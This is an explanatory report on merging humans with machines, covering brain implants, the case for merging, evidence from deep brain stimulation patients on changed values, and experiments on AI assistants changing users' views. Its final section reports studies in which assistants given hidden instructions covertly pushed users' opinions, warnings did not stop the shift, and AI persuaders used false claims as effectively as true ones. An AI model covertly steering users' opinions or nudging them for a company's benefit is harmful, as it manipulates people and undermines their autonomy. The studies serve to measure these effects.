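# Merging humans with machines: whether it would change people's values and moral status, and who should decide

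## What human-machine hybrids are and what is being asked about them

A human-machine hybrid is a being whose thinking depends partly on machinery and partly on a living human brain, or on one it descends from. Some people with electrodes in their brains arguably fit that description now, but most of the hybrids under discussion do not exist, such as computer simulations of particular people and people with largely artificial brains. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). In the past decade, the heads of several technology companies have adopted the idea as an answer to artificial intelligence (AI), so a speculation about the far future now figures in arguments about what to build.

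### Forms of integration and what exists in late 2026

The shallowest form of merger is an outside assistant that a person consults all day. Brain and machine exchange information only through the person's eyes, ears, hands and voice. Chatbots on phones already work like this. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, the entrepreneur Sam Altman listed this among the forms a merger might take, writing that people "could all just become really close friends with a chatbot".

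A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. Doctors have for decades treated Parkinson's disease and some other disorders with deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes deliver current to a region deep in the brain. Devices that read the brain well enough to control a computer are newer. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, uses a surgical robot to insert flexible electrode threads into the brain, and its software turns the activity of neurons into commands for a computer, phone or robotic arm.

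On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial named LINK, the kind of study a maker relies on when it later asks permission to sell its device. The trial is for patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The company counts more than 30 participants to date. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the company did not say how many people LINK will enrol or how long it will run, and that permission to test an implant is not approval of the implant. Ten months earlier the count was 21, with trials open in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to *Neuralink* (2026), a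 digest of the company's publications by the French enthusiast site Tesla Mag.

According to the company's own figures in that digest, an able-bodied person with a mouse transmits about 8 to 10 bits of information per second. Several participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 bits per second in his first week. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by assigning letters to imagined finger movements. Neuralink also says that it has recorded no serious adverse event from the device. If these reports are accurate, the implant is a very good substitute for a mouse and keyboard, which is a great deal for someone who cannot move, but they do not show that it gives the mind new powers of thought. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, likewise treat cognitive enhancement by implants as a prospect and observe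 that present uses are often medical.

A prototype from October 2026 combined a brain implant with an AI assistant. A participant in Neuralink's speech trial, who can no longer talk, thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent running on Grok, the AI model of Musk's company xAI, carries it out on his computer. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* report on the trial, which again follows the company's account, says that engineers built this and seven other functions in 72 hours at the man's home. He still gives an order that the machine carries out somewhere else.

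Altman also has an interface venture, Merge Labs, and descriptions of its method published before its launch differ. In August 2025, *The Tech Titans Are Coming for Your Brain* (Farahany, 2025) relayed reports of gene therapy that would modify brain cells so that an implanted ultrasound device could detect and modulate their activity. Two months later, *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams* (Buntz, 2025) described a method that would need no implant and would only read brain activity.

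Gradual replacement of brain tissue is conjecture. Surgeons would exchange parts of the brain for working substitutes, piece by piece, until little of the original remained. The closest documented design is in a patent that Neuralink received on 17 November 2026. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes how technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons, and light would send signals in. This would add living tissue without replacing any, and a patent does not show that anyone has made the device work in a person.

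Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, expects adding to the brain to achieve more than replacing parts of it, because the skull limits what replacement can achieve. Kitamura models two additions, a machine and an organoid, which is a piece of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In this model, a machine can raise total capacity without limit. However, Kitamura assumes that any processing that determines whether a person truly consents must happen in the brain, and that the flow of information between brain and machine, F, cannot exceed the natural brain's capacity, H. If the capacity to consent is a function g(H, F) that rises with both quantities, it can never exceed g(H, H), however powerful the machine becomes. An organoid raises this limit because it counts as part of the brain, but the risk to the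 person's identity grows with the organoid's size.

These results follow from Kitamura's assumptions, and no experiment supports them. The model makes identity risk depend only on organoid size, so a machine of any size is assigned zero risk. The model therefore cannot be used to assess whether a vast machine could also change who a person is. The point about consent is more useful because it states in simple terms the worry that a person might have far more thinking done on their behalf than they could ever check.

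An upload is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, meant to think as that person did. It would run entirely on machinery, so it would be a hybrid only in the sense that it was copied from a human brain. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and it is uncertain whether an upload would have experiences. Bownds (2026) describes an October 2026 article in *Nature* in which the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block give three reasons to think that AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be. If those reasons apply to every program on a digital computer, an upload might talk exactly like the original person but feel nothing.

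The deepest form of hybrid would be minds linked directly to one another, which is also the form least like anything in a clinic. No device lets two people share thoughts or experiences. Neuralink has moved a decoder, the software that interprets neural signals, from one participant to another, but no thoughts passed between them. With 99% of its internal settings frozen, the decoder outperformed the second participant's existing one, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. This suggests that different brains encode an intended movement in similar ways.

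### Who proposes merging, and why

Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, argued in 2017 for merging humans with machines to avoid conflict. He expected superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces all to arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. If two species both want to be dominant, he argued, they will fight, because only one can have what it wants. A merger would put everyone on "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", so he called it "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he thought, humans would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, the small program that starts a larger one, and then fade into a side branch of evolution.

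Hudson (2017), a blogger who replied within the year, pointed out that the argument assumes the machines would want to bring people with them. It also assumes that a merger would produce shared concerns. Two parties can share a body or a network and still want incompatible things, and a merged population could divide into new factions. Altman's wording has since softened. TechRadar quotes him as writing that "the merge happens slowly", and The Nation (2026) contrasts the older post with his May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants tools "to augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them".

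Musk gives much the same reason. "If you can't beat em, join em", he wrote in 2020, calling it Neuralink's mission statement. Stanford's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* reports this alongside the aim of Krishna Shenoy, a researcher in the same field, who wanted to restore a digital existence to people with the worst afflictions. Patients' results are evidence about Shenoy's aim but very little evidence about whether Musk's would work, because a paralysed person's control of a cursor doesn't test whether humans with implants could hold their own against a hostile AI.

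D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, argued for merging humans with AI at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2026. According to the talk's official description, on the podcast page for Phoenix's *Why humans should merge with AI*, he urges people to "eat the AI". He expects people to do so mainly to keep up with others. He predicted that a colleague will get a brain chip first and that others will hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". These remarks appear in the opening of a Politico report, which the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) republished. The report's writer doubts that any such change is imminent.

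According to Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), an automatically generated summary of the talk, Phoenix compares the merger to the one that gave complex cells their mitochondria, the parts that supply their energy. He warns that an AI that stays separate will replace humans. The comparison is less comforting than he seems to intend, because mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria and can no longer live on their own. A merger can succeed, in the sense of leaving many descendants, while one partner loses its independence. Phoenix's prediction about the workplace has a similar gap, since if people adopt implants because they can't realistically refuse, their adoption is weak evidence that they think the result is good.

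Other advocates care more about control. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* doubts that humans can collectively keep control of the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". Transhumanism, a movement to transform the species through technology, has an older motive that does not depend on a threat from AI. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* describes the movement's hope of ending "involuntary suffering". The philosopher Sarah Pessin (2026), by contrast, expects a "Cyborg Slide" over the next ten years, in which people gain abilities and lose parts of their humanity.

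### The claim that people are hybrids already

Some writers think people are already hybrids. The best-known defender of this view is the philosopher Andy Clark, who argues that people who think with writing and phones qualify because a notebook or a device can do work that everyone would call thinking if it happened inside the head. Nathan Gardels (2026), in *We Are Already Post-Human*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, reports a related view from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles. She holds that the self-contained, autonomous human never existed. People have always depended on other life, including the bacteria in their guts, and they now form "cognitive assemblages" with computers that share in their decisions. Gardels also reports the view of Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, that humans and machines are already fusing and that there will be no sudden threshold.

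Whether the claim is true depends largely on how broadly "cognition" is defined. *Cognition spaces* (2026) defines it as a graded capacity to sense, process and act upon information, which puts cells, brains and groups of humans and AI systems on one scale. Hayles, in *The end of being human*, uses a similarly broad notion and calls computational media the first technologies with cognitive abilities. If cognition is defined this broadly, the claim is almost true by definition.

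Calling every literate person a hybrid does not settle the practical dispute. Hayles's evidence, as Gardels gives it, is that without computers societies could not transport food, fly aeroplanes or run a stock market. That shows dependence, but cities also depend on sewers, and no one considers sewers part of the mind. A phone's user perceives what it displays through the senses and can doubt it or put the phone away, whereas current that an electrode delivers to the brain may alter a mood without presenting anything to doubt. And if the word "hybrid" covers every literate person, it no longer distinguishes what Altman and Phoenix propose, so one cannot infer that an implant or an upload would be as harmless as a notebook. Hayles herself, on Gardels's account, does not share the hope of uploading consciousness.

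### Preference, value and moral status

A preference is what a being is disposed to choose or want. A value, in the sense that matters for persons, is what someone holds to be worth wanting, and people use their values to judge their own preferences. In his post, Altman describes finding himself "extremely addicted to the internet", disliking it and trying to resist. The feeds had changed what he wanted from hour to hour, but not the standard by which he judged those wants. If he had stopped minding, his values would have changed too, but an observer who only counted his hours online could not have seen the difference.

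Moral status is how much, and in what way, a being counts morally for its own sake. Legal rights are what a legal system grants, and social standing is how others regard and treat someone. Having one of these doesn't guarantee having the others. Enslaved people had the same moral status as their owners, but the law denied them nearly every right. A company has legal rights, though few think it matters for its own sake. Hybrids with large advantages at work might gain wealth, deference and even special legal privileges, but that would not mean their pain counted for more than anyone else's.

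### The non-identity problem

Choices about hybrids are partly choices about who will exist, which raises what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government pays couples to conceive through clinics that select embryos suited to an implant at birth. One couple accepts and has a daughter, Ana. Her life is good on the whole, but she can never do without the implant, and its maker can alter it at will. Without the scheme, her parents would have conceived at another time, from a different egg and sperm, and had a different child. Ana would not exist, so the scheme has not left her worse off than she would otherwise have been. It is still natural to say that the scheme wronged her, but if it was wrong, the reason must be something other than ordinary harm to her.

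An implant for a child who already exists raises no such puzzle, because that child can be worse off with it than without it. Advocates of merging face the same puzzle. If later generations of hybrids would be different people from the ordinary humans who would otherwise have been born, advocates cannot easily claim that being hybrids makes those generations better off.

### Four questions and the evidence that bears on them

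One question is whether hybrids would come to value different things. Studies of patients with implants provide direct evidence, but the patients are few and ill, and relief from illness can by itself change what a person wants. Experiments with AI assistants involve many more people but only the shallowest form of integration. Models of competition instead address which values would become common if some hybrids outcompeted others. Those values could spread even if no individual ever changed their mind.

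Whether hybrids would have a different moral status is mainly a philosophical question, because moral status can't be measured, but facts also bear on it. For example, if an upload has no experiences, it would have little or no moral status on many accounts. Surveys can show how people would be inclined to treat altered humans, which is evidence about their social standing.

A separate question is whether human-like life has what philosophers call final value, meaning that it is worth continuing for its own sake and not only for the good it does to those who live it. The evidence on this question consists of arguments and considered judgements about cases, and surveys can show how widely people share those judgements. Much depends on what happens to values, since a population of hybrids that still loved, grieved and joked as people do would trouble fewer people than one that had stopped.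 Successionists, who hold that humans should willingly hand the future to AI systems even if humans go extinct as a result, deny that these human traits need to continue.

The last question is who is entitled to decide whether humans merge with machines. Current law and regulation cover only narrower decisions. The FDA will judge whether LINK has shown an implant to be safe and effective for certain patients, not whether humanity should merge with machines. Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge would need worldwide coordination. Whether anyone alive is entitled to decide for people not yet born is a question for political and moral philosophy. The choice would affect those people most, but opinion surveys cannot include them.

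## Whether brain implants have changed patients' values

Patients who have lived for years with electrodes in their brains provide the closest direct evidence on whether hybrids would come to want different things. Surgeons had treated more than 100,000 people with deep brain stimulation by 2016, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation* (Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen, 2016). The studies that bear on values had at most a few dozen patients each, and most measured mood, personality or social life. These are imperfect substitutes for values, because a person can become more irritable or more outgoing without changing their mind about what is worth wanting.

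### Two patients and what happened when the current stopped

Leentjens and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, described a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. He became manic three years after surgeons placed electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a region deep in the brain that helps control movement. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood-stabilising drug did not help. Adjusting the stimulation restored his insight and judgement but made his Parkinson's symptoms so severe that he could not leave his bed, and his doctors found no setting that avoided both problems. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) add that the margin between the two states had narrowed as his disease progressed.

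The doctors considered the patient competent to decide about his treatment when the stimulator was off, so he made the choice in that state. He could leave it off and live in a nursing home, lucid but bedridden, or have it on and live on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. He chose the ward and went to a regional psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment.

The case shows that electrical stimulation of the brain can drastically change a man's behavior and that the change can be reversible. It is weaker evidence about values, because he lost his capacity to judge while manic and it is not clear that he gained new standards. When lucid, he knew the harm mania had done him and still preferred it to lying in bed, which mostly shows how bad advanced Parkinson's disease is.

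Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, cite this patient as an example of a "threshold effect", in which stimulation moves someone above or below the legal standard for making their own decisions. In a "supra-threshold effect", which comes closer to a change in values, the patient meets that standard whether the device is on or off but chooses differently in each state. Their example is Ruth, an invented patient with Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low and she finds the risks of cancer surgery unacceptable, but with it off she feels able to face the operation. Meier and D'Sa also cite research that found changes in risk aversion among real Parkinson's patients with stimulators.

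Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors ask patients with brain stimulation about treatment twice, once with the stimulation on and once with it off, and treat matching answers as unaffected by it. This would also make a good experiment, because the same person would answer both times at the same stage of the disease. But it would miss anything that stimulation had changed permanently. Meier and D'Sa note that inserting electrodes scars the tissue, that there may be minor long-term changes in the brain, and that the effects of the current can take a few hours to wear off. Switching the stimulation off also brings the symptoms back, so a patient might answer differently because they are stiff and miserable.

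*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes the best-known change of taste under stimulation. The patient, "Mr. B.", had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) for 46 years. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and he later had behavioural therapy. Within six months his score on a standard OCD scale fell from 33, which is extremely severe, to 8, which is mild. For decades he had listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs, without caring much about music. About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio. He then bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and played almost nothing else for years. When the stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

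Mantione and colleagues think that the immediate return of the old taste suggests a direct causal link. They rejected the idea that Mr. B. had simply acquired a new obsession, because the music gave him pleasure and he felt no discomfort when he couldn't listen to it. Another possible explanation is that stimulation made him more confident, and that this confidence drew him to Cash's music. He had begun to call himself "Mr. B. II", a new and improved version, and he felt like the hero of a film when he listened to Cash. The on/off pattern does not exclude this explanation, since his confidence may have faded along with the current. He also said that "it seems as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS", and a blinded test, in which he did not know whether the device was on, would at least have ruled out the effect of his own expectations.

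On any of these explanations, Mr. B.'s preference demonstrably changed. It is unknown whether he also came to judge his preferences by a different standard. He approved of his new self, but he did so while the stimulator was on, so the stimulation may have influenced his approval.

A woman with severe OCD stopped smoking and lost weight after stimulation of the same region, according to *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*. It remained unclear whether the stimulation was responsible. If she had long wished to quit, her behaviour may have changed to match values she already held.

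### What groups of patients and their families report

Striking cases get published, so they can't show how common such changes are. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, assessed 29 Parkinson's patients before surgery and again 18 to 24 months after it, using rating scales and unstructured interviews. The patients moved much better and had a better quality of life, and their cognition had not changed significantly, but their social adjustment had not improved. Marital conflicts occurred in 17 of 24 couples, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had worked before surgery went back to work. Ethicists often cite the study for patients who felt estranged from themselves. Its abstract mentions problems with how patients perceived themselves and their bodies, but it gives counts only for marriages and jobs, not for estrangement.

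A marriage may come under strain because the patient has become a different sort of person, or because a spouse who has been a carer for years is suddenly no longer needed. The finding is not universal. American patients interviewed for *Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Its Earlier Use for Parkinson's Disease* did not think stimulation had affected their relationships, and one said it had helped, though their spouses might have answered differently.

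Relatives seem to notice changes that patients don't. *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation in patients with Parkinson's disease* (Lewis, Maier and colleagues, 2014) used semi-structured interviews to assess 27 patients before surgery and one year after it. Six of the 27 patients (22%) thought their personality had changed, while 10 of 23 caregivers (43%) thought the patient's had. Standard rating scales did not adequately capture the changes that patients described. Patients who already had a tendency to hypomania, a mild form of mania, were more likely to perceive a change, so surgery may have brought out an existing tendency in some of them.

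The shares are much higher in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025), which studied 17 Parkinson's patients with stimulators and 15 with a pump that delivers the drug levodopa into the intestine. Each patient and a close relative, usually a spouse, marked whether each of 44 characteristics had increased, decreased or stayed the same in the patient since treatment began. Among the 17 stimulator pairs, 12 patients and 13 relatives reported lower extraversion in the patient, and 11 patients and 14 relatives reported higher neuroticism, meaning anxiety and emotional instability.

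The difference between patients and relatives was statistically significant for only one trait, agreeableness. Eight of the 17 stimulated patients thought they had become more agreeable, while seven relatives (four, according to the paper's abstract) thought the patients had become less agreeable.

These percentages probably overstate the changes somewhat. Scharfenort and colleagues counted a trait as changed if the scores for its eight to ten items added up to anything other than zero, so a single item could be enough. Lewis and colleagues used a more demanding test, which was whether patients perceived a personality change at all. The stimulated patients in the 2025 study were also thinking back over a median of four years. Many of the people the researchers first contacted never returned a usable questionnaire, and those who had noticed a change may have been more willing to reply.

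OCD patients give more positive accounts. Most of the 18 interviewed for *Becoming more oneself?* described the changes after surgery as becoming more themselves. Like Parkinson's patients, they reported that they approached others more directly, voiced their opinions more freely and were more irritable and impatient. For someone whom anxiety has held back for decades, this is usually a welcome correction, but in Parkinson's disease it can more easily become disinhibition. OCD patients have the operation to change how they think, feel and behave, while Parkinson's patients mainly want to move better.

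How a patient felt before surgery also seems to matter. For *I Miss Being Me*, Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 Parkinson's patients after surgery. Patients whose illness had made them feel more alienated from themselves also felt more estranged after the operation.

*The Lived Experiences of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Shahmoon, Smith and Jahanshahi, 2019) addresses values the most directly of these studies, but it is also one of the smallest. Interviews with 10 men revealed "a new appraisal of values and the future", alongside relief, gratitude and disappointment. This may well be real value change. But many people go through something similar after a serious illness or an unexpected reprieve, so the men may have rethought their priorities because they had been given more good years, rather than because a current they could not perceive had altered those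 priorities directly.

### Separating the current from the disease, the drugs and the relief

A patient who seems different two years after surgery has had two more years of disease, usually a different dose of drugs, and relief from symptoms that may have dominated their life. Any of these could change what they want.

Parkinson's disease can itself alter personality. Some family members and patients in *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* described impulsiveness, selfishness or emotional outbursts after surgery. In some cases, these traits had developed during the illness and became stronger. Other changes appeared in the first weeks or months and then went away, and some lasted.

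Scharfenort and colleagues' pump patients had no electrodes, so they help to isolate the electrodes' effect. Ten of the 15 reported lower conscientiousness, meaning that they had become less organised and disciplined, almost the same share as among the stimulated patients (11 of 17). Eight reported higher neuroticism, and 11 of their relatives reported it in the patients. Much of the change that patients and relatives notice after deep brain stimulation therefore also occurs without it.

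The results for extraversion were different, with pump patients tending to see themselves as more extraverted and stimulated patients as less. Scharfenort and colleagues suggest that drugs may partly explain this, because after implanting a stimulator, doctors usually reduce dopamine medication, which encourages people to explore and seek novelty. The comparison is rough because patients were not randomly assigned to the two treatments, and the pump patients had been on theirs for a median of only six months.

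The effects of symptom relief are harder to separate from those of stimulation, because stimulation is meant to relieve symptoms. In *The burden of normality as a model of psychosocial adjustment*, Baertschi, Flores Alves Dos Santos and colleagues apply an idea from epilepsy surgery to Parkinson's patients. Someone who has organised their life around an illness may struggle when it recedes, because they and their family suddenly expect a normal life. This could explain many of the troubled marriages even if the current did not directly affect personality.

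In OCD, it may not make sense to separate changes in a patient's preferences from recovery. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that changes which count as side effects in a movement disorder may be part of recovery from OCD, where the treatment targets thoughts and feelings. If a person no longer wants to wash their hands forty times a day, that change in preference is the intended result of treatment.

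The timing of a change can help show whether the current caused it. A change that comes and goes within hours of switching the device on or off probably comes from the current, or at least from something that varies with it, such as mood. Slower changes could also come from the patient adapting. In *Beyond the Numbers*, a 2026 study of quality of life in OCD patients, one patient said that depression had lifted almost at once but the OCD had taken about six months. Another patient had finished school and just found a job. Anyone's outlook might shift over such a period. Mr. B.'s taste for Johnny Cash doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because it took half a year to appear but vanished as soon as the batteries died.

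### The dispute over personality change

Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued in a review that the ethical debate about deep brain stimulation causing personality change had gone further than the evidence supported. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) agree that ethicists should fit their claims to the evidence, but they doubt that the trials the review calls for could settle whether stimulation directly causes such changes.

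Suppose researchers randomly assign patients to stimulation or to drugs alone, and half the stimulated patients become bolder while the other half become more withdrawn. The averages of the two groups could be identical even though the stimulated patients had changed. If the averages did differ, the cause might still be relief from symptoms, because randomisation cannot separate that from a direct effect of stimulation. Repeatedly switching the stimulator on and off in individual patients would reduce both problems, but only for effects that reverse quickly.

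The complaint that the evidence is thin is still justified. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review covering ten years, included 77 publications. Of these, 65 were opinion pieces, commentaries or literature reviews, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 were original articles with quantitative data. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, also list the lack of randomised trials among the general limitations of the research. Such trials are feasible. Witt, Daniels and colleagues (2008), in *Neuropsychological and psychiatric changes after deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, ran one across several centres, but it examined psychiatric and cognitive changes, not what patients value.

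Some clinicians write as if thin evidence for a change showed that nothing changes, which it does not. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, describes shifts in personality or identity as uncommon and typically mild and transient. *Shaping the Future of Psychiatric Neurosurgery*, from the same year, cites decades of clinical experience to argue that transformative changes are rare, and describes patients who say "I feel like myself again". Clinical experience deserves some weight, since doctors would probably notice if many patients changed drastically. It is much less reliable for subtler changes, which standard scales missed in the study by Lewis and colleagues and which caregivers reported more often than patients did. In *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders* (2016), the neurosurgeon Cyron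 argues against denying mental side effects, but grants that results are ambiguous and that large, experienced centres tend to report milder ones.

There is good evidence that stimulation can alter mood and behavior in some patients, because in a few of them the effect reversed when the current was changed. It is still unclear how often stimulation changes personality. Researchers have hardly tested whether it changes values, because they rarely ask patients what they think is worth wanting, and even more rarely ask before surgery.

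### A device that only reads signals

A device that reads the brain without stimulating it can still affect how people see themselves, even though it cannot send current into a reward circuit. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed 6 of the 15 Australians who received an experimental warning system for epilepsy that treatment had failed to control. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, software learned each patient's patterns, and a hand-held unit signalled when a seizure was likely, so the patient could take medication or get somewhere safe.

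Four of the six patients felt more confident or more in control. One of them said, "I don't think it changed me as a person". Another said of the device, "it became me", and "with this device I found myself". A fifth patient ignored the warnings and carried on as usual. The sixth, who had been depressed before, became depressed again. She had never really thought of herself as epileptic, but the unit was "always beeping and always red", so she felt sick all the time, not only during seizures. The researchers did not interview relatives, and they caution that they cannot tell from patients' own accounts whether those accounts are accurate. They read one patient's feeling that "nothing could stop me" as a possibly distorted view of what she could do.

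The patient who ignored the warnings could disregard what the device displayed, whereas the manic man in the Netherlands could not ignore the current from his stimulator. Findings about deep brain stimulation may therefore not carry over to implants that only read brain activity, such as those that let paralysed people control a cursor. But the case of the depressed patient shows that information someone cannot get away from can also change them. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues add that it is unclear how well results from older stimulators apply to newer "closed-loop" devices, which respond to the brain activity they detect.

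### From patients to healthy people

All of these patients were ill, and their devices were meant to relieve a tremor, a compulsion or the fear of the next seizure. An enhancement would give a new capacity to someone who was already well. Gordon and Seth think such implants raise basic questions about "who—and what—we are, and ought, to be", but no study of patients can measure the effects of enhancement implants.

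The more reassuring results are especially hard to apply to healthy people. When OCD patients say that they have become more themselves, they mean a self that the illness had obscured. A healthy person whose wants changed after getting an implant for memory or attention could not explain the change as recovery. They would also lack the relief that makes many patients willing to put up with side effects.

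The alarming results may not apply to healthy people either. The Dutch patient had late-stage Parkinson's disease, and no setting could control his movements without making him manic. A healthy brain might tolerate stimulation better, or it might tolerate it worse over several decades or at the higher doses that people could seek if the current felt good. To find out, researchers would first have to justify brain surgery on people who did not need it. They would then have to ask these volunteers what they judged worth wanting before they received an implant, and ask them and their families again for years afterwards.

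## Whether AI assistants change what their users think and want

Unlike brain implants, AI assistants already have vast numbers of healthy users, so researchers can test their effects in large randomised experiments. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, call AI advisers "intellectual augmentation", a category that includes tools that improve people's decisions without improving their abilities. A calculator, for example, gives correct answers without making its user better at arithmetic. They also warn that a company could design an adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company but conflict with the users' ethical commitments.

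Most of the experiments measured opinions on particular questions, such as whether to allow fracking. Someone who learns something new about groundwater can change their mind about fracking while caring about clean water and cheap energy as much as before, so a changed opinion is weak evidence of a changed value. It is also weak evidence of a changed preference, since people often don't act on their opinions.

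### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society when it helped one group, and that it is bad for society when it helped the other.

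Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Convenience explained some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished quickly. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the effect persisted among those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. This difference, about a fifth of a standard deviation, is usually considered small.

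Few participants noticed the bias. The assistant's suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those who probably already agreed with it and 30% of those who probably disagreed. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments fully explain the shift, because it was present from the first sentence and did not build up gradually. The shift may also occur because people partly infer what they think from what they have just written.

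The researchers did not ask for participants' opinions before the task, in case stating a view made people stick to it. They asked after the task what participants had believed before it, and the assistant seems to have influenced those answers too. If so, people's memories of their earlier views are a poor way to tell whether their views have changed.

A follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, fixed this problem. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some had autocomplete that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before they began. The autocomplete moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. Opinions shifted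 even among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who accepted none of the suggested words.

For the second experiment, the team recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who had the biased assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's did not. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant types "In my view" and the assistant completes the sentence with the argument that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. About three-quarters of assisted participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

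The team told some participants that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and told others just afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "We told people before, and after, to be careful", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. This casts some doubt on users' own critical judgement, one of the safeguards that Erler and Müller propose. Their other main suggestion, that outside bodies certify advisers, does not depend on users noticing bias.

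These results also weaken the argument that a screen differs from an electrode because users can doubt what a screen shows them. Participants could have doubted every suggestion, but most saw no reason to, and a warning did not protect those who received one.

Still, the experiments show what a biased assistant can do, not how biased everyday assistants are. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias. The follow-up measured only short-term effects, and both studies measured opinions rather than values. The death penalty is a moral question, so a new opinion about it could reflect a new value, but a participant could also accept the constitutional argument without changing their view of what murderers deserve.

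### Persuasion in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI with human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

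AI systems moved attitudes 13 to 14 points further than the control conversation did. Randomly recruited people moved them 4.7 points further, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. Most of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations, and after that they reached 9.7 points.

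The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive on average. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. People seem to have been responding to what they took to be facts about the policy, so changed values probably do not explain most of the effect.

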